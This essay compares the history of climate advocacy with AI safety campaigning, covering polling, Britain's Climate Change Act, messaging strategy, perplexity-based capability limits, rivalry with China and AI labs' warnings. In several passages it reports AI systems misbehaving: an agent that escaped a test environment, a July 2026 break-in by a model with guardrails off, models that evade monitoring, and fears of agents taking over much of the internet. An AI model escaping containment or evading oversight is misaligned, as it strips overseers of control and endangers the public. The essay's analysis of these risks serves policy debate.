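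Judging by the polls, passing the line doesn't seem to have discredited the cause. In March 2025, two months after scientists confirmed the record, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that the news exaggerated global warming. A year later 32 percent did, the lowest figure since 2006. Trump's return to office probably contributed more to that drop than the record temperature did.

Americans did grow more resigned about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey from March in which 62 percent of Americans said countries wouldn't do enough to avoid the worst effects, nine points more than before. Among Democrats the figure rose 18 points in four years, to 69 percent. Mann would expect such people to disengage, but 87 percent of Democrats still wanted the federal government to do more. Expecting to lose evidently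 doesn't stop people from supporting a policy in a poll, though it may still stop them from giving up their time for it.

AI forecasters have a harder version of this problem, because they put dates on an event. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027 and, in one of two endings, goes on to kill nearly everyone. The group said things could well take longer, and by early 2026 it had moved its estimated dates back by several years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) then moved them much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving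 before 2029 at only 50%.

Good forecasters change their estimates when the evidence changes, but someone who follows the subject through headlines has heard 2027, then the 2030s, then 2027 again. The scenario's title couldn't change with the estimates, so opponents will quote it for years if 2027 passes quietly. Even if the forecast is right, the confirmation will come too late to be useful.

Campaigners could instead tie a demand to what AI can do, such as requiring outside tests before a company lets a model run its research. That kind of demand doesn't expire, though it sounds less urgent than a year on a book cover. Nobody seems to have tested how much trust campaigners lose when a date they predicted turns out to be wrong.

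### Waiting for a disaster

*Notes from the other existential risk* says that many climate people believe, but rarely say, that a big enough crisis would force governments to act. The article lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and this year's European heatwaves, none of which produced change on the scale of the problem. It cites the philosopher Roman Krznaric's explanation that rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old system. The climate cause had crises and plenty of ideas, but for a long time it had hardly any disruptive movement.

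The nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011 is a decent test of Krznaric's view, since every government faced the same crisis. Germany had a mass anti-nuclear movement going back to the 1970s and an earlier phase-out law to return to. It shut eight reactors within months and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. Britain had no comparable movement by then and went on planning new reactors. Both responses fit what Krznaric would predict.

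Other cases fit Krznaric's argument less well. In December 1952 a smog killed thousands of Londoners, and by 1956 Parliament had passed a Clean Air Act, with ideas from an official committee and no mass movement. It's also easy to look back at a great reform and find a crisis, a movement and an idea. A stricter test would count the times when all three were present and no reform followed, but Krznaric doesn't base his argument on such a count.

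For AI, the obvious candidate for a crisis is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and Sanders and Casar had a proposal ready within weeks. *Notes from the other existential risk* expects public attention to fade as it did after climate disasters, when shock gave way to a counter-argument and then to other news. Here the counter-argument is that the model's guardrails had been deliberately switched off for the test. The paper concludes that a movement is the missing part, and the only one advocates can build themselves. Few of the people who signed up to PauseAI's British branch in September turned out for its London march in November.

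### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain has the best example of lasting support for climate action, although the support lasted mainly among politicians. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would bind future governments to cut emissions. Nearly 200,000 people contacted their members of Parliament about it. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December and wanted to soften his party's image, took up the idea, and the Labour government didn't want to look less green than the Conservatives. In October 2008, weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

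The Climate Change Act committed Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero. The government must cap emissions for each five-year period about twelve years ahead. An independent expert committee recommends the level of each cap and reports to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course. Ministers must reply to these reports, which make any failure public. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy didn't explain well enough how it would meet the caps, and ordered a better one.

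The law stayed in force through the recession, the fall in public belief in climate change around 2010 and five Conservative prime ministers. Rishi Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol cars but did not change the Act. By 2024 emissions were about half their 1990 level and the last coal power station had closed, though the switch from coal to gas had begun well before 2008 and accounted for much of the fall in emissions.

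Both the wide and the narrow strategy deserve some credit for the Act. A mass letter-writing campaign got it onto the agenda, and a committee of specialists made it work. But neither kept the parties together for good, because they agreed only as long as each leader gained something by agreeing. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, saying that it had raised energy costs. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who had signed up to net zero, called this a "catastrophic mistake". Reform UK, which rejects net zero, was leading the polls at the time and taking Conservative voters.

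The public had also had little say in the 2019 target, which the Commons approved after about ninety minutes of debate, without a vote. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023), writing about the energy transition in general, warn that reformers who ignore public opinion can help their opponents into office. The Act has already lasted a long time, and the next British election need not happen until 2029.

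### Saying less about climate

Some Democrats in the United States concluded that the word "climate" was itself the problem. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank that opened in September 2025, soon published *The First Rule About Solving Climate Change: Don't Say Climate Change*. The institute's polling found that voters in contested states mostly accepted that climate change was a problem but cared far more about the cost of living, so it advised candidates to talk about energy bills. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, calls this sort of advice "climate hushing".

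A month later Bill Gates, one of the biggest donors to climate technology, wrote in a memo that climate change was serious but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He urged governments to spend money better by judging their efforts by human welfare, especially health and farming in poor countries, instead of by temperature alone. Within days Trump had turned the memo into a signal to Republicans, announcing that he had won the war on what he called the climate hoax and that Gates had admitted being wrong. Gates said this badly misread him.

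Searchlight is right about salience, but the evidence is weaker for any claim that the subject repels voters in general. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 42 percent of registered voters wanted to hear more from candidates about reducing warming and 23 percent wanted to hear less, but those who wanted more were mostly Democrats. Among liberal and moderate Republicans, 19 percent wanted more and 27 percent less. Among conservative Republicans, 11 percent wanted more and 50 percent less. So the advice suits a candidate who needs Republican votes much better than one who needs Democrats to turn out.

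Candidates may not have to choose between talking about climate and talking about affordability. Covering Climate Now's *Americans Care About Climate Change More Than You Think* (2026) noted in February that climate had become less visible in the news while "affordability" had become the new buzzword, and that two in three Americans think warming affects the cost of living. Democrats then won Congress in November. Supporters of saying less about climate will take some credit for that, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere, whatever they said about it.

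Politicians' silence about climate also does harm that doesn't show up in election results. People already underestimate how many others want action, and they're unlikely to correct that if the politicians who agree with them stop mentioning it. Silence also leaves laws undefended. Research on the Inflation Reduction Act, described by Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, found that Biden usually credited a different law when he spoke about new projects, and that the spending had won the Act little support by the time Congress repealed much of it. AI campaigners who plan to win safety rules by talking only about jobs and chatbots should expect the same difficulty when somebody tries to repeal the rules on dangerous models.

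### What deserves the credit

Agreement between party leaders is the best-supported explanation for why public support lasted. Britain's parties mostly agreed for 17 years, and the country's climate law survived a recession and a fall in public belief in climate change. American party leaders split, and Republicans' worry about climate change never recovered. The study that followed the same Americans from 2008 to 2011 adds evidence about individuals. None of this evidence is experimental, and Britain is only one country, so the evidence is moderately strong at best. Campaigners can't order politicians to agree, which makes the finding hard to act on, but the Big Ask suggests they can sometimes make agreement in politicians' interest if they act before the parties have taken sides.

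Institutions that force a government to report on itself probably helped too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the consensus that created them. The best evidence for sustained contact, through a six-week course or months of advertising, comes from a few studies that followed people for less than a year, and support for a law has to last much longer.

Disasters, cheap solar panels, and messages of doom or hope explain little of why public support for climate action lasted. Gallup recorded its big rise in worry about climate change by March 2017, four months before "The Uninhabitable Earth" appeared and more than a year before Greta Thunberg's first strike. Worry was at 45 percent before that wave of alarm and 46 percent near its height. Hopeful advocates got their best news in 2022, when Congress passed a climate law, and the next spring worry was at its lowest in a decade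 of otherwise steady concern. Either kind of message may have recruited activists, which these polls can't measure, but neither moved the public as a whole enough to show up in Gallup's results.

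## Where the comparison between climate and AI breaks down

The history of climate advocacy can guide AI campaigners only as far as the two problems are alike. The people who have compared the problems at length think they are alike enough for that history to be useful, but they draw different lessons from it.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate professional, lists mistakes to avoid, such as basing everything on one threshold. Second Thoughts is more encouraging. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did in 2023, when the essay appeared, and nobody could see how the world would manage without coal. The essay therefore argues that people overwhelmed by AI should build organisations now and expect the solutions later. Dahlgren thinks both problems now persist mostly for lack of political will, because fixes exist and governments don't adopt them.

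In Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an energy researcher calls AI "climate change on steroids" and borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that a small chance of an unbearable loss can justify strong policies, even if the most likely outcome is tolerable. This argument works just as well for AI. But it's a reason for governments to act, and it doesn't help campaigners persuade them.

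### A few laboratories and billions of emitters

Almost everyone causes greenhouse gas emissions by driving, cooking or buying things. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and they depend on chips that very few factories can make. The climate professional therefore thinks AI might be the more tractable problem, at least for now.

AI campaigners can mostly ignore what climate advocates learned about changing the habits of billions of people, and they may not need much public money either. Second Thoughts points out that limiting warming means rebuilding much of the world's machinery for trillions of dollars, while AI safety measures would cost a trivial amount by comparison. That is fair for testing rules, but it leaves out the benefits people lose by waiting, and AI companies and their customers would lose a great deal from a long pause.

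Delay also has opposite effects on the two causes. Planning disputes and slow permits hold up wind farms as well as coal plants, so climate campaigners who were good at blocking projects had to learn to get others built. Advocates who want AI to slow down can keep blocking projects because delay serves their goal.

Fossil fuels, like AI, come mostly from a small number of companies, which supports the comparison. InfluenceMap, a research group, traced about 80 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022 to 57 producers. But those producers weren't easy to regulate, because billions of customers needed what they sold.

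The number of AI developers may also grow. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, a British research centre, who argue that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as more companies can build them. They want societies to prepare for those systems too, for example by strengthening their defences against cyberattacks. The lesson about adaptation that the climate movement learned late therefore still applies to AI, and it will matter more if the number of developers rises.

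### Damage by degrees and a single failure

Each tenth of a degree of warming does a little more harm. Second Thoughts argues that most AI risks are similar, since each advance in AI may bring somewhat more spam, crime and unemployment. The exception is loss of control, which might happen at a threshold that nobody can locate and might be impossible to undo.

The climate lesson that partial victories count is weaker for extinction risk from AI. A country that misses its emissions target by a third has still prevented some floods, but delaying extinction by a few years is hardly a success. Societies also couldn't learn from extinction the way Londoners learned from the smog of 1952.

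However, when the threshold is unknown, a little restraint is more valuable than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that AI could advance by ten more equal steps and the threshold is equally likely to be at any of them. Taking seven steps would carry a 70 percent chance of disaster, and stopping at six would cut that to 60 percent. Each step avoided lowers the risk by ten percentage points, much as each fraction of a degree avoided limits the harm from warming. But the campaign could never show anyone the disaster it had prevented.

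The same difference affects present-harms framing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, reader Eugene Norman argues that future climate damage is today's damage accelerated, whereas narrow AI needn't lead to superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog, disagrees.

Norman is right about some harms, such as biased hiring software, which won't grow into a machine that escapes human control. But the Hugging Face break-in seems to be an early, small case of the larger danger, and Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, treats it that way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable but no better-behaved agents could take over much of the internet. Campaigners can therefore still apply the lesson about present harms if they choose harms that share a cause with the catastrophe.

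### Decades and years

Congress passed its first big climate law 34 years after James Hansen's testimony. In 2023 Second Thoughts advised AI campaigners to plan for a similarly long campaign, arguing that the really serious risks would come in the middle and long run. Three and a half years later Amodei was giving timelines in months, and the Resources essay refers to catastrophe within several years. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* asks climate researchers to reconsider how they divide their work between near-term and long-term questions, since AI risks may arrive before many effects of warming.

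If these people are right, AI campaigners can't wait for a generation of voters to grow up with the issue. Public support may also have to last for only a few elections instead of forty years. But a few elections are enough to undo a lot of policy. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, so the lesson about agreement between parties still applies.

A slower pace would give campaigners and researchers more time, which is partly why Amodei now wants one. He thinks a year or two of extra work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

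Second Thoughts endorses physicist Jess Riedel's point that people who want coordination later should start coordinating now. The Kyoto Protocol cut emissions very little, but it got governments used to counting and reporting them. A weak agreement among AI labs to pause in 2023 could have built similar habits, even if researchers had learned nothing from the pause itself.

### The search for a yardstick

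Climate campaigners have a continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958 and a panel of scientists who report to governments. The Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, calls this advantage "legibility". AI risk has no comparable measure, and experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Dahlgren thinks the most striking difference from climate is how little anybody understands about the effects of very advanced AI, for example on jobs.

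AI risk campaigners can't tell people that 97 percent of scientists agree, as climate campaigners can, or put a numerical target into law, as Britain did for emissions in 2008. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel can't report a consensus that scientists haven't reached.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

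Suppose a model has to guess the next two words of a sentence. It gives the right first word a 1 in 2 chance and the right second word a 1 in 8 chance, for a combined chance of 1 in 16. Two guesses at 1 in 4 would give the same result, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

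Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a lab that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

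The main objection is that perplexity measures only the first half of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just above GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

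Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. The first is that loss reflects only part of a model's training. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on a general index of capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model sooner.

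A company could also stay under the limit, with almost no downside, by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. And limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants at least as much attention on how much of the work of building new models AI now does.

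Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. He may be right, but a limit needs only a number that rises with the danger, just as a speed limit needs only a measure of speed and not a theory of careless driving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, raises a more serious problem for the proposal, which is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If he is right, nobody knows where to put the limit.

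Defenders of the climate comparison can point out that climate measures also depend on arbitrary choices. Governments convert methane into carbon dioxide equivalents by comparing the two gases' effects over 100 years, and a 20-year comparison would make methane count for about three times as much. Governments still wrote targets and laws in those units. The 1.5 degree target was partly arbitrary too. A rough measure can be useful if independent people do the measuring, as Britain's climate committee does, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet provide for independent measurement.

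### Substitutes and benefits

Climate policy won support more easily once clean energy became cheap. A utility that doesn't care about warming may still build a solar farm to save money. "Second Thoughts" argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI, and suggests that nuclear weapons controls may be a better model for AI than climate policy.

DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, resisted regulation for years, then supported an international limit in 1986, when it expected to sell replacements. No AI company can expect to sell a replacement for advanced AI.

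Amodei would partly disagree, because Anthropic's founders hoped to make safety something that companies compete on. Businesses want software that follows instructions, and customers don't want agents that attack strangers' websites. But customers can punish only the failures they see. A model that behaves well for years, then fails once when it becomes powerful enough, would sell very well until that failure.

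The climate professional also thinks restraint is harder to argue for with AI because nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heat homes and run ambulances. But people can get heat and transport from other sources, whereas nobody else is offering the cures that AI companies promise. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Campaigners who ask for a delay therefore have to answer people whose parents are ill now and might benefit from those cures.

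Campaigners can answer that limits on the most powerful new systems would not affect today's tools, including the AI that medical researchers already use. This argument works better for a slowdown than for a permanent ban. It also suits hope framing, because campaigners can promise that the cures will come a little later, with less chance of disaster.

The climate lesson about local benefits does apply to AI, though it may help the industry more than its critics. The Resources essay notes that towns often support coal mines and oil wells despite the pollution because they get jobs, royalties and school funding. It recommends that AI developers offer similar benefits, and that the government put some AI profits into a permanent fund, as Alaska did with oil. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund. If it paid households as Alaska's does, millions of voters would have a reason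 to want AI companies to grow quickly.

### Rivalry with China

American politicians also used China as a reason to delay climate policy, and the Senate made the same argument about developing countries when it voted 95 to 0 before Kyoto. For years climate advocates saw China as a wrecker because it refused binding targets and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The climate professional concludes that AI campaigners shouldn't write China off, and suspects that talk of an arms race is convenient for American labs that want to avoid rules at home.

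China had a commercial reason to make solar panels, but it has no such reason to slow down its AI companies. Cheating also has different effects. If one country ignores its climate target, the cuts made elsewhere still reduce warming, but if one lab builds a system that escapes control, everyone else's restraint may have been pointless. The Paris Agreement could let each country choose its own target because a partial effort was still worth having, while a treaty on superintelligence probably couldn't give countries that choice.

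An international AI agreement would also be harder to check than a climate one. A power station's emissions can be estimated by satellite, but from outside, a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one streaming films. Some proposed treaties would track the chips instead. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among three steps and promises it only "to the extent this is possible". The rivalry with those governments also matters in US politics, where Republican voters care more than Democrats about staying ahead.

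An agreement may still be possible. A government that thought its own labs might lose control of AI would have a selfish reason to slow down, and governments rarely had as strong a selfish reason to cut carbon dioxide. Whether Chinese leaders believe their labs might lose control is an empirical question. The climate case shows that attitudes in Beijing can change within fifteen years, but that is little comfort to someone who expects superintelligence in three.

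### Companies that warn and build

Exxon's scientists began forecasting global warming in the late 1970s. When Geoffrey Supran and colleagues checked the forecasts in 2023, they found that between 63 and 83 percent had accurately predicted later warming. In public, the company stressed uncertainty. In 1998, a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute wrote a plan that defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. After journalists uncovered Exxon's research in 2015, campaigners had an obvious villain and a slogan, "Exxon knew", and many lawsuits followed.

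AI campaigners can't expose the danger as a corporate secret, because the companies announce it themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls human control "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits".

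Amodei gives the fullest defence of doing both. If careful people refuse to build AI, he argues, humanity either loses the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

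An AI lab can argue that AI is safer if a responsible company builds it. An oil company can't make the same argument, because a barrel of oil puts the same carbon into the air however responsible its owner is. So the climate demand to keep fossil fuels in the ground doesn't transfer neatly to AI, and it makes some sense to care which company builds it. But every lab can use this argument to justify joining the race, and each new competitor makes the others hurry. Amodei himself says that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

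#### Are the warnings marketing?

The Ethics Centre thinks that warnings from the people building a technology deserve heavy weight. Many people distrust them, since a company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is powerful. An oil company, by contrast, couldn't sell petrol by advertising warming. This distrust may help explain why quotes from company heads didn't move conservatives in the dial tests.

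Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, holds a subtler version of the view that Amodei uses fear as advertising. Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, believes that Amodei means what he says but that his concern comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Other critics want more alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open his warnings with stories about AI's great potential, which would be a strange way to begin if he were using fear to advertise.

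Outsiders can't know what executives believe, but they can look at what a company gives up when it warns about AI. In September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, and Constantin quotes its statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". Publishing its perplexity scores also showed rivals how its models were performing. Both actions offer a little evidence that the concern is real, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the pause hurt its competitive position.

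OpenAI's political record is evidence on the other side. In April 2026 the company published policy ideas that critics called a cover for avoiding regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth group that works on AI laws, told Fortune (2026) that the document was a real improvement, but also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in the super PAC network Leading the Future. Brockman was one of the network's biggest donors, but was backing away from it by the time he signed the essay in favour of limits.

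A company can also warn that AI might kill everyone while concealing specific dangers, such as which tests its model failed last month. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter accusing the companies of hiding risks from the public, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*. This is the closest AI parallel to Exxon. The climate lesson that governments must force companies to disclose what they know therefore still applies.

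#### Whether any lab can be an ally

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the climate movement learned decades ago not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He complains that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran campaigner, also describes people and experts on one side and corporations and governments on the other, as with climate, but calls Anthropic "notably less bad" than its rivals.

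The oil industry also had a company that was less bad than its competitors. In 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, broke with other oil companies and said it was time to take precautions against warming. BP later adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". It kept selling oil, and in 2025 it cut its planned spending on renewables and put more into oil and gas. BP's record shows that a company can sincerely admit a problem and still drift back to its main business when shareholders complain, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic will do the same.

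Karpf applies this doubt to the first step in Amodei's plan, in which outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each lab with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that without the threat of fines the evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

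Pay makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the people they work beside earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company.

Amodei has promised to let evaluators in anyway, and he wants governments to require the same of other labs. If governments did, the banking comparison would be much stronger, and Karpf's argument amounts to a case for passing a law requiring this quickly. It would still matter who wrote the law. Karpf thinks it's a mistake to let the industry shape its own rules, however good its leaders' intentions.

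The two sides may be arguing about different kinds of alliance. Safety groups can support the same bill as Anthropic without vouching for the company, just as OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit law. USCAP was riskier because the climate groups had to rely on companies that could leave. But refusing all contact with the labs would also do harm, because much of what the public knows about them comes from current or recently resigned employees, and few oil workers gave climate campaigners as much help.

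### Easier to govern and harder to campaign on

People who list these differences tend to reach one of two conclusions, and the table shows where each comes from.

| Difference from climate | Climate lesson it affects | Effect for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few labs | Change how billions of people live | Easier to govern |
| Delay helps the cause | Learn to build as well as block | Easier to campaign on |
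| One failure might be final | Partial victories count | Harder to campaign on |
| Years to act | Play a long game | Harder to do either |
| No agreed measure | Use the consensus and a legal target | Harder to do either |
| No cheap substitute | Make the clean option pay | Harder to do either |
| Unique promised benefits | Lead with hope | Harder to campaign on |
| A race with China | Let each country set its own pace | Harder to govern |
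| Companies admit the danger | Expose the cover-up | Easier to govern, mixed for campaigns |

The main argument that AI is easier to govern than emissions is that a government would have to control far fewer people. Inspectors could visit every leading lab in a week. But this advantage helps only if governments want to use it, and it shrinks as more companies learn to build powerful models. Rivalry with China could cancel much of it, since an American government could inspect every American lab and still be afraid to slow them down.

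There is a strong case that extinction risk from AI is harder to campaign on than climate change, because people can't see it, measure it or remember it happening before. The case is much weaker for AI in general. Opponents of data centers won nearly every local vote in November, and majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, a level of bipartisan support that American climate campaigners haven't had for a long time. Campaigners who want testing rules may therefore have an easier job than climate advocates did. Those who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence need to convince the public of the extinction risk, which is the hardest part of the argument to show, and they need China to agree.
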